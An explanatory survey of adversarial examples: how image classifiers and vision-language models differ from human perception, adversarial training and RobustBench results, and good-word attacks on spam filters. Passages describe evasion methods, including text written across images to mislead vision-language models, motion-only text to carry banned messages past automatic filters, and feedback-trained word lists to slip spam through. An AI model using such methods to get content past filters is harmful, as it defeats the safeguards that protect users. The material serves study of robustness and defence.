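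Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. An ordinary classifier cannot express this difference because it has to choose a label from its list. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could guess the label when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, as Goodfellow's does. Their results therefore mostly concern changes people can see, and do not establish how much people pick up from fainter ones.

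### When only the model can still name the picture

The usual adversarial attack makes a small change to an image that alters the model's prediction. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) presents the reverse, a program that makes a large change but leaves the prediction the same. The program follows the gradient to keep the loss for the true class low while keeping the image at least a chosen distance from the original. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the object dissolves into coloured noise, but the network still predicts the correct class with almost complete confidence.

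In a pilot test, five people made 260 judgements, some on the attacked pictures and some on pictures with random noise of the same size. The distance measure is the one used in the relabelling experiment, where the limit was 0.5.

| Distance from the original | People right | People who "cannot tell" | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
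| 12 | 9% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 100% |

At the two largest distances, people were right on about 3 of 35 judgements. Five people are too few for precise figures, but a fall from 85% to below 10% is unlikely to be due to chance. But random noise of the same size left people right only 5% to 8% of the time at these distances, so the fall does not show that the attack is especially effective against people.

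At the largest distance, a second network that had no part in the attack still correctly classified 48.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 14.5% of those with random noise. So the attack left some evidence that another network could use, although people apparently could not. This advantage disappeared on larger photographs, which suggests that the evidence remaining in them was specific to the attacked network.

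These pictures are a problem for any system that asks a person to check only the doubtful cases. Borji tested two common detection methods based on the network's outputs, and neither flagged any of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The network is right about the original photograph, but a person asked to confirm its answer would have almost no evidence to judge it by.

### Shape against texture

If people give so little weight to the features that influence the networks, they must rely mainly on something else, commonly thought to be shape. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a test, called cue conflict, using pictures in which an object's shape suggests one class and its surface texture suggests another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin.

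Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how Geirhos's team made the pictures. A program for imitating artistic styles repainted 160 pictures of objects with textures from 48 others, producing 1,280 pictures in 16 classes. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape score = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

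A score of 1 means every counted answer followed the shape, and 0 means every one followed the texture. Kim's team report a texture preference of 0.77 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which corresponds to a shape score of 0.23. The other scores below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Shape score |
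|---|---|
| People | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on pictures with captions | 0.60 |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.99 |

All three models are several years old, but researchers still find the same pattern in 2026. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes conventional networks as relying more on texture, and generative models, which learn to produce pictures, as relying more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks relied mostly on texture, but that training them with guidance from language made them rely more on shape.

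Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's shape score than the idea that learning to generate pictures teaches a model to see as people do. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine texture. When they blurred the pictures given to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its shape score rose steadily too, and with moderate blur its mistakes became more like people's. The eye also loses fine detail, especially in a brief glimpse, and the people in this test saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Some of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from how sharp a picture each receives.

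One weakness of the score is that it ignores pictures in which a model names neither the shape nor the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same 0.8 as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that when ordinary convolutional networks could choose any of their labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the misleading texture from the background, leaving it only on the object. Without any change to the networks, this raised the scores of ordinary ones about as much as training meant to reduce reliance on texture had.

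Kim's team built a new test with clearer pictures, in which 88 people agreed much more about what the textures were. ResNet-50's bias toward texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is practically no bias. Six larger models, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, were all biased toward shape. The popular claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is too simple, because it partly reflects one set of pictures and fits larger models less well than older convolutional ones.

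### Other conflicts in newer models

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven conflicts between cues besides the one between texture and shape. They used recent vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. Each test picture combined objects from different classes. Some merged the broad shading of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and others had the name of a different object written across them. The researchers also collected answers to the same pictures from 54,122 people.

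| Share of answers that followed | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shading, not fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| The object, not the written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| The picture in front, not the one behind | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| The positions of the light and dark waves, not their strengths | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

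All three models relied less on broad shading than people did, but written words interfered with them to very different degrees, and interfered with two of them less than with people. The models therefore do not share a single way of processing images that differs from people's. People's preference for broad shading also depends on viewing conditions, because fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant picture.

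A written word is the simplest attack on such a model. Anyone can see the word, and about a third of people's answers followed it too, but a person who knows the task can disregard it. When the researchers told the models to go by the object, they could also do this, and at least 96% of their answers followed the object.

Instructions worked less well for other cues. When told to go by the fine detail, Gemma-4-12B did so 66.7% of the time, up from 55.9% without the instruction. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the part of the model that processes pictures passes on little easily readable information about several of the cues that resist instructions, so the part that handles language has little of that evidence to use. When the researchers trained a few extra inputs for the picture-processing part, they could steer the choice between fine detail and broad shading, and between front and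 back, 87% to 99% of the time. Users therefore can't assume that a model will use the evidence they tell it to look at.

### Pictures designed to divide the models

A classifier can resist small changes to an image and still disagree with people about larger ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four classifiers trained to resist small changes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels.

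None of the four classifiers matched people's answers better than its rivals. Their agreement with people ranged from 48.6% to 51.3% on pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree. The average had to be 50%, because two of the four gave opposite answers on every picture, so each person agreed with one of them. In a simulation, a classifier that matched human judgement scored about 86%, close to the accuracy of predicting a person's answer from the majority of other participants.

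The researchers also tested 17 similar classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people any more often. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pictures on which classifiers of the same general kind disagreed.

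### What people see and models miss

Conversely, vision-language models have trouble with some patterns that people read easily. When someone looks along a tiled floor, the tiles appear smaller and flatter with distance, which shows how steeply the floor slopes away. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail at judging slant from texture in this way. Many networks use texture to name objects, but they cannot necessarily use it for everything people do. Training on labels such as "dog" and "truck" does little to teach a network to measure slant.

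Models can also miss a large shape made up of smaller things. For example, a model can correctly name every house and tree in an image without detecting the face they form. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, earlier studies found that vision-language models largely missed such shapes and that worked examples did not help.

Some videos contain text that is visible only through motion. Each frame shows only random dots, but from frame to frame the dots inside the letters drift one way and those outside drift the other. People can read the letters while the video plays but not when it is paused. A model that analyses a few frames separately cannot read the text, however well it reads ordinary text.

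A short program can find the pattern, though. It shifts one frame by the distance the background has moved and subtracts it from the next frame, which cancels out the background and leaves the letters as patches of noise. A model that can write and run code could in principle do this itself, so being unable to read the video directly would not be a permanent limit.

An attacker can get a banned message past an automatic filter without calculating a gradient or knowing anything about the filter's weights, just by putting the message in a form that people can read and the filter can't. This trick is easier to stop than a faint perturbation, because anyone who watches the video can see the message, and the filter's owner can then add a program that reads it.

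## Training classifiers to resist small changes

Ordinary training gives weight to every feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones. Adversarial training, now the standard defence against adversarial examples, alters each training picture within a set limit to mislead the network as much as possible, then adjusts the network until it gives the right answer anyway. This makes networks much harder to fool with small changes, but less accurate on unaltered pictures. An attacker can still fool them with changes that would hardly affect a person.

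### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x, y), where x is an input and y its label. Ilyas and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as minimising

the average of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y) ],

where Δ(x) is again the set of changes the attacker may make. The part in brackets is the largest loss that any permitted change can cause. Training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

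The example with 10,000 faint measurements and one plain one shows why this training removes fragile features. With the simplest loss, a weight of w on a faint measurement raises the average score for the correct class by 0.03w. But the attacker can shift the measurement by 0.06, which lowers the score by 0.06w, so in the worst case the weight reduces the average score by 0.03w. Training therefore reduces the weights on all the faint measurements to zero. A weight of w on the plain measurement raises the average score by 0.90w, and the attacker can lower it by only 0.06w, so training keeps that weight.

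The resulting classifier is right 95% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. Adding up the faint measurements gave 99.87% accuracy without an attack, so resisting the attack lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

The engineer also has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be. If she assumes shifts of at most 0.02, each faint measurement still contributes 0.03w − 0.02w = 0.01w in the worst case, so training keeps all 10,000 of them. An attacker who uses shifts of 0.06 then defeats the classifier.

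For a neural network, nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so the engineer searches for it by following the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took seven steps for each picture, then updated the weights using the altered picture and its true label. The engineer has to repeat the search in every round, because the network has changed and the old attack may no longer be the worst one. With ten steps per picture, this training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Mouton, Rabe and colleagues in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*.

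On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues attacked networks with changes limited to a total distance of 0.5, as in the relabelling experiment. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to zero. An adversarially trained network was less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 90.83%, but still classified 70.90% of the attacked pictures correctly.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest known attack of a given size. The figure can be too high if the attack is weak. Some defences only make the gradient hard to follow, so a standard search fails to find harmful changes that still exist.

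RobustBench is a public leaderboard designed to prevent such errors by testing all networks with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks that researchers have adapted to a particular defence, and it records each network's lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. Its main list covers CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel value. In April 2026 the best entries from each year were as follows.

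| Year of publication | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best network's robust accuracy is 73.71%, so it misclassifies about one photograph in four under attack, compared with about one in sixteen without an attack. It still ranked first in June, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The April list contained nothing newer than 2024, so the lack of recent progress may be partly because researchers have stopped submitting networks.

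Much of the improvement came with more data and larger networks. The 2024 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Extra data plausibly helps because a network that can't rely on fragile features has to learn more from the others.

Even these figures are provisional, because a different attack can lower them. The second entry on the list added a step to the winning network to suppress small variations in its features. It scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step reduced its score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tested it with a transfer attack, using pictures made to fool the network it was based on.

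A mathematical proof of a network's accuracy under attack would ensure that no later attack could lower the figure. However, the one network on the list with a stated proof is guaranteed to classify only 32.24% of the photographs correctly under attack, and it classifies only 44.73% correctly when there is no attack.

All these figures also depend on the size of the change. Crawford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with increasingly large changes. It classified 61.6% of the photographs correctly when the limit was 8 steps, 14.2% at 16 and 1.4% at 32. People with enough time can generally still name the right object at 32 steps.

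Crawford's team found that reversing the features several networks share took an average change of about 13 steps for adversarially trained networks, compared with about 3 for ordinary ones. Adversarial training therefore forces an attacker to make a change about four times as large, but the attacker can still reverse the features.

### Rebuilding the training pictures

If fragile features are in the data, an engineer might avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by removing them from the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues tried this in the same study as the relabelling experiment.

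They first trained one network adversarially. Its second-to-last layer turns a picture x into a list of features, g(x), from which the last layer computes the answer. For each training picture x, they took another training picture at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's features for it were close to those for x:

x_r = the picture that minimises the distance between g(x_r) and g(x).

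The researchers gave the rebuilt picture x_r the label of the original picture x. If x showed a dog and the starting picture showed a truck, x_r would have the features that the robust network computed for the dog, but the features that network ignored would come mostly from the truck. Because they chose the starting pictures at random, these ignored features did not predict the label.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures, without using any attacks in training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the features of an ordinary network.

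| Training | No attack | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network was trained without any attacks, yet it classified nearly half the pictures correctly when attacks were limited to a size of 0.25. The control did not have this effect, so rebuilding the pictures is not enough by itself. The choice of features in the training data affects how vulnerable a network is to attack.

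But the new network was still much easier to fool than the robust network that had supplied the features. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked it on three sets of pictures, with changes limited to 0.25. Under attack, it was right on 77% of the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, 62% of new pictures rebuilt in the same way and 48% of ordinary photographs. They attributed part of the loss to the network's robustness not carrying over fully to new pictures, and part to differences between rebuilt pictures and real ones.

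Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026, this time limiting how much each pixel value could change. With a limit of 8 steps, the network trained on rebuilt pictures was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The network trained on the control pictures also scored 2.0%, so rebuilding the pictures gave no benefit at this limit.

This does not contradict the original result, because the attack was stronger. A change of 8 steps in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture adds up to a distance of 1.74, more than three times the larger limit that Ilyas and colleagues used. With a limit of 3 steps, the network trained on rebuilt pictures was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. Training on rebuilt pictures therefore protects a network against very small changes, but not against changes of the size most researchers use for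 testing.

One possible reason was that the network had learned robust features but remained open to attacks that exploit quirks specific to it. Crawford's team checked this by scoring attacks on how strongly they affect other networks. At 8 steps, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, the range the team associates with such quirks. Most attacks changed features that similarly trained networks shared, so the fragile features seem to have returned.

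One explanation is that robust features contain fragile ones. A picture rebuilt to show a dog's ears also contains the fine patterns that go with them. Both the patterns and the overall shape predict the label, so a network trained in the ordinary way may rely on the patterns instead of the shape. The pictures alone therefore do not determine which features the network will compute.

To test this, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the pictures again, using the features of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new pictures looked mostly like the random ones they started from, as they do when the features come from an ordinary network. The team compared them by eye, and the sorting method may count oddities of the rebuilt pictures as shared features. Still, both results fit the finding of Springer and colleagues that fragile and robust features overlap. If the explanation is right,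 cleaning the data cannot replace adversarial training, which penalises the network for using a fragile pattern whenever it appears.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench lists with such ordinary networks.

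| Test | Networks | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against an ordinary network of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

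Only two networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. In about half the cases, Bunzel could not find an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one instead. With exact matches only, the mean losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. This makes sense if telling similar classes apart depends more on faint details.

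Whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends on the data. It is unavoidable in the example with 10,000 measurements, because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues also give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. No one knows which example real photographs resemble more. The leaderboard suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable, because the best networks have become both more robust and more accurate since 2018.

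### Five medical tasks

In medicine, losing a few points of accuracy can mean missed diagnoses, so it matters how much the fragile features contribute to accuracy. Mouton and colleagues studied this on five collections of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that a common class can't dominate the result.

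For each collection, they trained three networks. They trained the first in the ordinary way. As in the relabelling experiment, they trained the second only on altered images with randomly chosen new labels, changing each image by up to 4 brightness steps. They trained the third adversarially with the same limit. Its loss had two terms, one for wrong answers on the original image and another, multiplied by 5, for how much its answer changed under attack.

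The second network correctly classified 59.24% of ordinary PathMNIST images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% of the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Medical images therefore contain fragile features that help with diagnosis. These figures may somewhat overstate how much those features help, because of the leakage from visible features that Goh found with random labels.

The other two networks show what happens when training discourages the use of fragile features.

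| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| PathMNIST, attacked | 0% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| OctMNIST, attacked | 0% | 59.00% |

The corrupted images had changes that can happen without an attacker, such as blurring, noise, altered contrast and file compression. The ordinary network was almost useless on these images, and the adversarially trained one did much better. Across the collections, adversarial training lowered scores on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where it did not help.

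A likely reason is that blur and compression also destroy faint patterns, so a network that relies on those patterns loses much of its evidence even when nobody is trying to mislead it. But adversarial training gave only partial protection. On PathMNIST, the robust network did worse on corrupted images than under attack, presumably because the corruptions were much larger than 4 steps.

A hospital that always uses the same equipment might therefore prefer the ordinary network, while one that receives scans from many places might prefer the robust one. Training the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images might also provide the same benefit with less computation. Mouton and colleagues did not try this, but they acknowledge that it might narrow the gap. They also tested only one network design, on images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the ones doctors read.

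Adversarial training may make a network's answers easier for a doctor to check. Mouton and colleagues map which pixels in a CT slice of a kidney most affected the answers of two networks. The adversarially trained network's map concentrates on the relevant anatomy and changes little after an attack, while the ordinary network's map looks almost like noise and changes completely. This is a single example, and they say it is unclear whether doctors would accept lower accuracy in exchange for answers that are easier to check.

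### When faint features mislead without an attacker

In the cases described so far, fragile features helped on clean images and did harm only on altered ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that these features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. In October 2026, the researchers compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

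| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The robust network is 5.7 percentage points less accurate overall. Only the standard network is right on 10% of the photographs, and only the robust network is right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this second group "jammed", because they think faint features drown out the visible evidence. Across 17 robust networks, the jammed share ranged from about 3% to 5%.

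The researchers tested this by removing the finest detail from the jammed photographs. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of them correctly, up from none. On photographs that both networks had already classified correctly, the same filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%.

The researchers then copied the fine detail of jammed photographs onto other photographs. In only 0.17% of cases did the network give the same wrong answer it had given for the jammed photograph. The detail misleads the network only when combined with the rest of the photograph it came from, unlike an attack pattern that works on many photographs.

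Cropping 2% off a photograph's edge often changed whether it was jammed. Of the 2,140 jammed photographs, 738 stopped being jammed, but 873 others became jammed, so the total hardly changed. The jammed photographs also differed greatly between network designs. An engineer therefore could not solve the problem by removing them.

These experiments probably overstate how many errors the faint features cause. Two networks with similar accuracy usually disagree on some photographs, whatever features they use. When researchers select photographs that a network gets wrong, almost any small change will correct some of the answers, because the accuracy starts at zero and can only rise. The large turnover after a slight crop is consistent with many of these photographs being borderline cases. The recovery after filtering suggests that fine detail contributes to some of the errors, but the 4.3% is better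 read as an upper limit for this pair of networks.

### Noise that a network calls a cat

Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to small changes in its training pictures, but most possible pictures are not close to any photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined how networks classify those other pictures.

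Researchers began with random noise, choosing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture independently between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient to adjust these values until the network's confidence in one class, such as "cat", exceeded 90%. For an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise to a person. They repeated this from many starting points to collect a sample of the pictures that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

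They wanted to know how widely these pictures spread through the space of possible pictures. Mathematically, the set always has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a picture that is safely above 90% stays above 90% after a tiny change in any direction. So they used two measures of effective dimension, which depend on how the sampled pictures vary.

The first, the participation ratio, starts with the variance of the samples along each of their main directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

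participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3² ÷ 3 = 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.44 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The second measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m for a share of about m^(−d) of the samples. With 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away for about 15% of the samples. With 500 dimensions, this practically never happens. When the dimension is high, the method underestimates it unless there is an enormous number of samples, so the researchers treat its results as minimum values.

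An ordinary network classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its "cat" pictures, like those of other classes, had a participation ratio of about 3,060, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real photographs of one class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the neighbour method gave about 20.

The gap was even wider for larger pictures. On ImageNet, where a picture has 150,528 values, the network's pictures had a participation ratio above 130,000, while real photographs had about 20.

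The researchers found the same with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions instead of with a fixed list of classes. CLIP gives real photographs a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description. They easily found noise that scored 0.6. The effective dimension was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison with real photographs somewhat overstates the difference between these networks and people, because people would also recognise a cat in a drawing or a slightly noisy photograph. But a large difference would remain, because people would not recognise anything in the noise that these networks confidently label.

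### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" pictures fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must have one close by. They illustrate the idea with a simplified model in which the network's pictures of one class form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

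(D − d) ÷ 6 + max(0, √(d ÷ 6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, a random picture and the ellipsoid's random centre differ by an average squared distance of 1/6, and no point of the ellipsoid can be any closer. The second term covers the other d directions, where the random picture is about √(d ÷ 6) from the centre and the ellipsoid reaches out to R.

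The researchers drew the ellipsoid's radii at random between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula works out as follows.

| Dimension d | First term | Second term | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,052 ÷ 6 = 508.7 | 0, since 1.8 is less than 19.3 | 508.7 | 22.6 |
| 3,060 | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 | (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 10.9 | 12.9 | 3.6 |

The squared distance between two random pictures is 512 on average, so a class with 20 dimensions is hardly closer to a random picture than another random picture is, while a class with 3,060 dimensions is much closer. The formula's estimate for the 3,060-dimensional class is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball. Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, or a distance of about 7.

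Even that distance is too large to explain adversarial examples by itself, because an attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can move a picture by at most 1.74. The model shows why a higher dimension brings a class closer, but real networks must have some other property that brings the wrong classes close enough for an attacker to reach.

### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have classes with lower effective dimension, and those classes should be further from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with no robust accuracy to some of the best on RobustBench, and both predictions held. The average squared distance from random noise to a class was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for the classes with the lowest dimension. Distances from real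 photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

Even for the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, compared with 10 for real photographs. Some classes had lower ratios. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the lowest were 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses. When the researchers started from noise and raised the network's confidence in these classes, some of the results were recognisable animals. To make this network confident, the procedure apparently had to add features that people use too.

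The correlation does not prove that high dimension causes fragility, for several reasons. The first is that fragility could itself produce the high measurement, because of how the researchers collected the pictures. The pictures started as pure random noise, which has a participation ratio of about 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a small change to the noise makes the network classify it as a cat, so the collected pictures remain almost pure noise and the ratio stays high. If the network is hard to fool, the pictures have to change more and become more alike, which lowers the ratio.

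The 90% threshold also selects pictures that are unusual for robust networks but normal for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. This difference alone could make the robust networks' sets smaller.

One of the 18 networks fits the explanation poorly. It had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every other class. A network can evidently become considerably more resistant to attacks while its classes still spread through a large part of the space.

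In principle, a classifier can be fully resistant and still have classes of very high dimension. In the example with 10,000 measurements, adversarial training produced a classifier that uses only the plain measurement. Its class A includes inputs with any values in the other 10,000, so the class extends in all those directions, but shifts of 0.06 never change the classifier's output.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why robust networks have classes of lower dimension. But if a network ignores faint patterns, making it answer "cat" requires larger, more visible ones, which would also move the pictures away from noise and make them more alike. The two explanations may therefore describe the same change. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to lower the dimension of its classes. A more direct test would be to train networks this way,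 with the same data, design and confidence levels, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

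## Spam and malware filters

In the experiments with pictures, researchers limit how far an attacker may change each pixel so that the picture still looks the same. Spammers and malware writers, who attack real systems, face a different limit. A spam message can look quite different as long as the reader still understands the offer, and a malicious file can double in size as long as it still does its damage. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how spammers began writing "vi@gra" once filters had learned the usual spelling.

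### Adding up words

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. In training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, then gives the word a weight:

weight = log(share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate email containing it).

The filter gives positive weights to words that are more common in spam and negative weights to words that are more common in legitimate email. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

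Suppose the threshold is 0 and the weights of the suspicious words in a message add up to +4. If spam and legitimate email are equally common, this score means the odds are about 55 to 1 that the message is spam. The sender now adds ten harmless words with a weight of −0.5 each. The total falls to 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1, which puts the chance of spam at about 27%, so the filter delivers the message. The reader gets the same offer with ten extra words at the end.

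None of the ten words is strong evidence on its own, since a weight of −0.5 means only that a word is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate email as in spam, but they work together, like the 10,000 faint measurements. The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent of the others, so ten words pasted in a row count as much as the same words in a real letter. In the mailing-list message *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the weakness to filters accepting an innocent word "no matter where it appears".

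Most such filters levelled off at about 99.9% accuracy on ordinary mail, according to Yerazunis (2004) in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*.

### One filter against another

A spammer still has to find words with negative weights. Paul Graham, who popularised these filters, points out in *So Far, So Good* that random words do little because most of them have never appeared in the filter's training mail. He had argued in 2002 that the useful words were the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient used at work, which spammers had no way of knowing.

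John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam-filter project, demonstrated a way to find words that get spam past a filter at a conference at MIT in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes the test. When he added random words to a short spam message, POPFile let through only 0.04% of the copies. He then put a remote image in each message to show the attacker whether it had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past POPFile.

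The second filter never had access to the first one's weights. But the attack needed thousands of messages to one person's mailbox, and an email program that doesn't load remote images would have cut off the feedback. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought the attack might be worthwhile against a large group of people who share one filter. Graham's argument about private words was weaker than it seemed, because when Graham-Cumming looked at uncommon words on public web pages near his own email address, he found that his filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail.

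Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would need. They trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy. Both add up weights, but maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels.

| How the spammer chooses the words | Words to get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes | Past maximum entropy |
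|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | never works | never works |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By testing them on the filter | 30 | 30 |

Random words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Four collections of English text supplied words much more common in ordinary English than in spam. The collection that was best for fooling one filter was the worst for fooling the other, so a spammer who did not know which filter a recipient used would have had trouble choosing one.

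The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it gave some words much larger negative weights. Adding the word with the most negative weight moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to getting through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter was more vulnerable than naive Bayes to a spammer who knew which words lowered its spam score most, but not to one who had to guess them.

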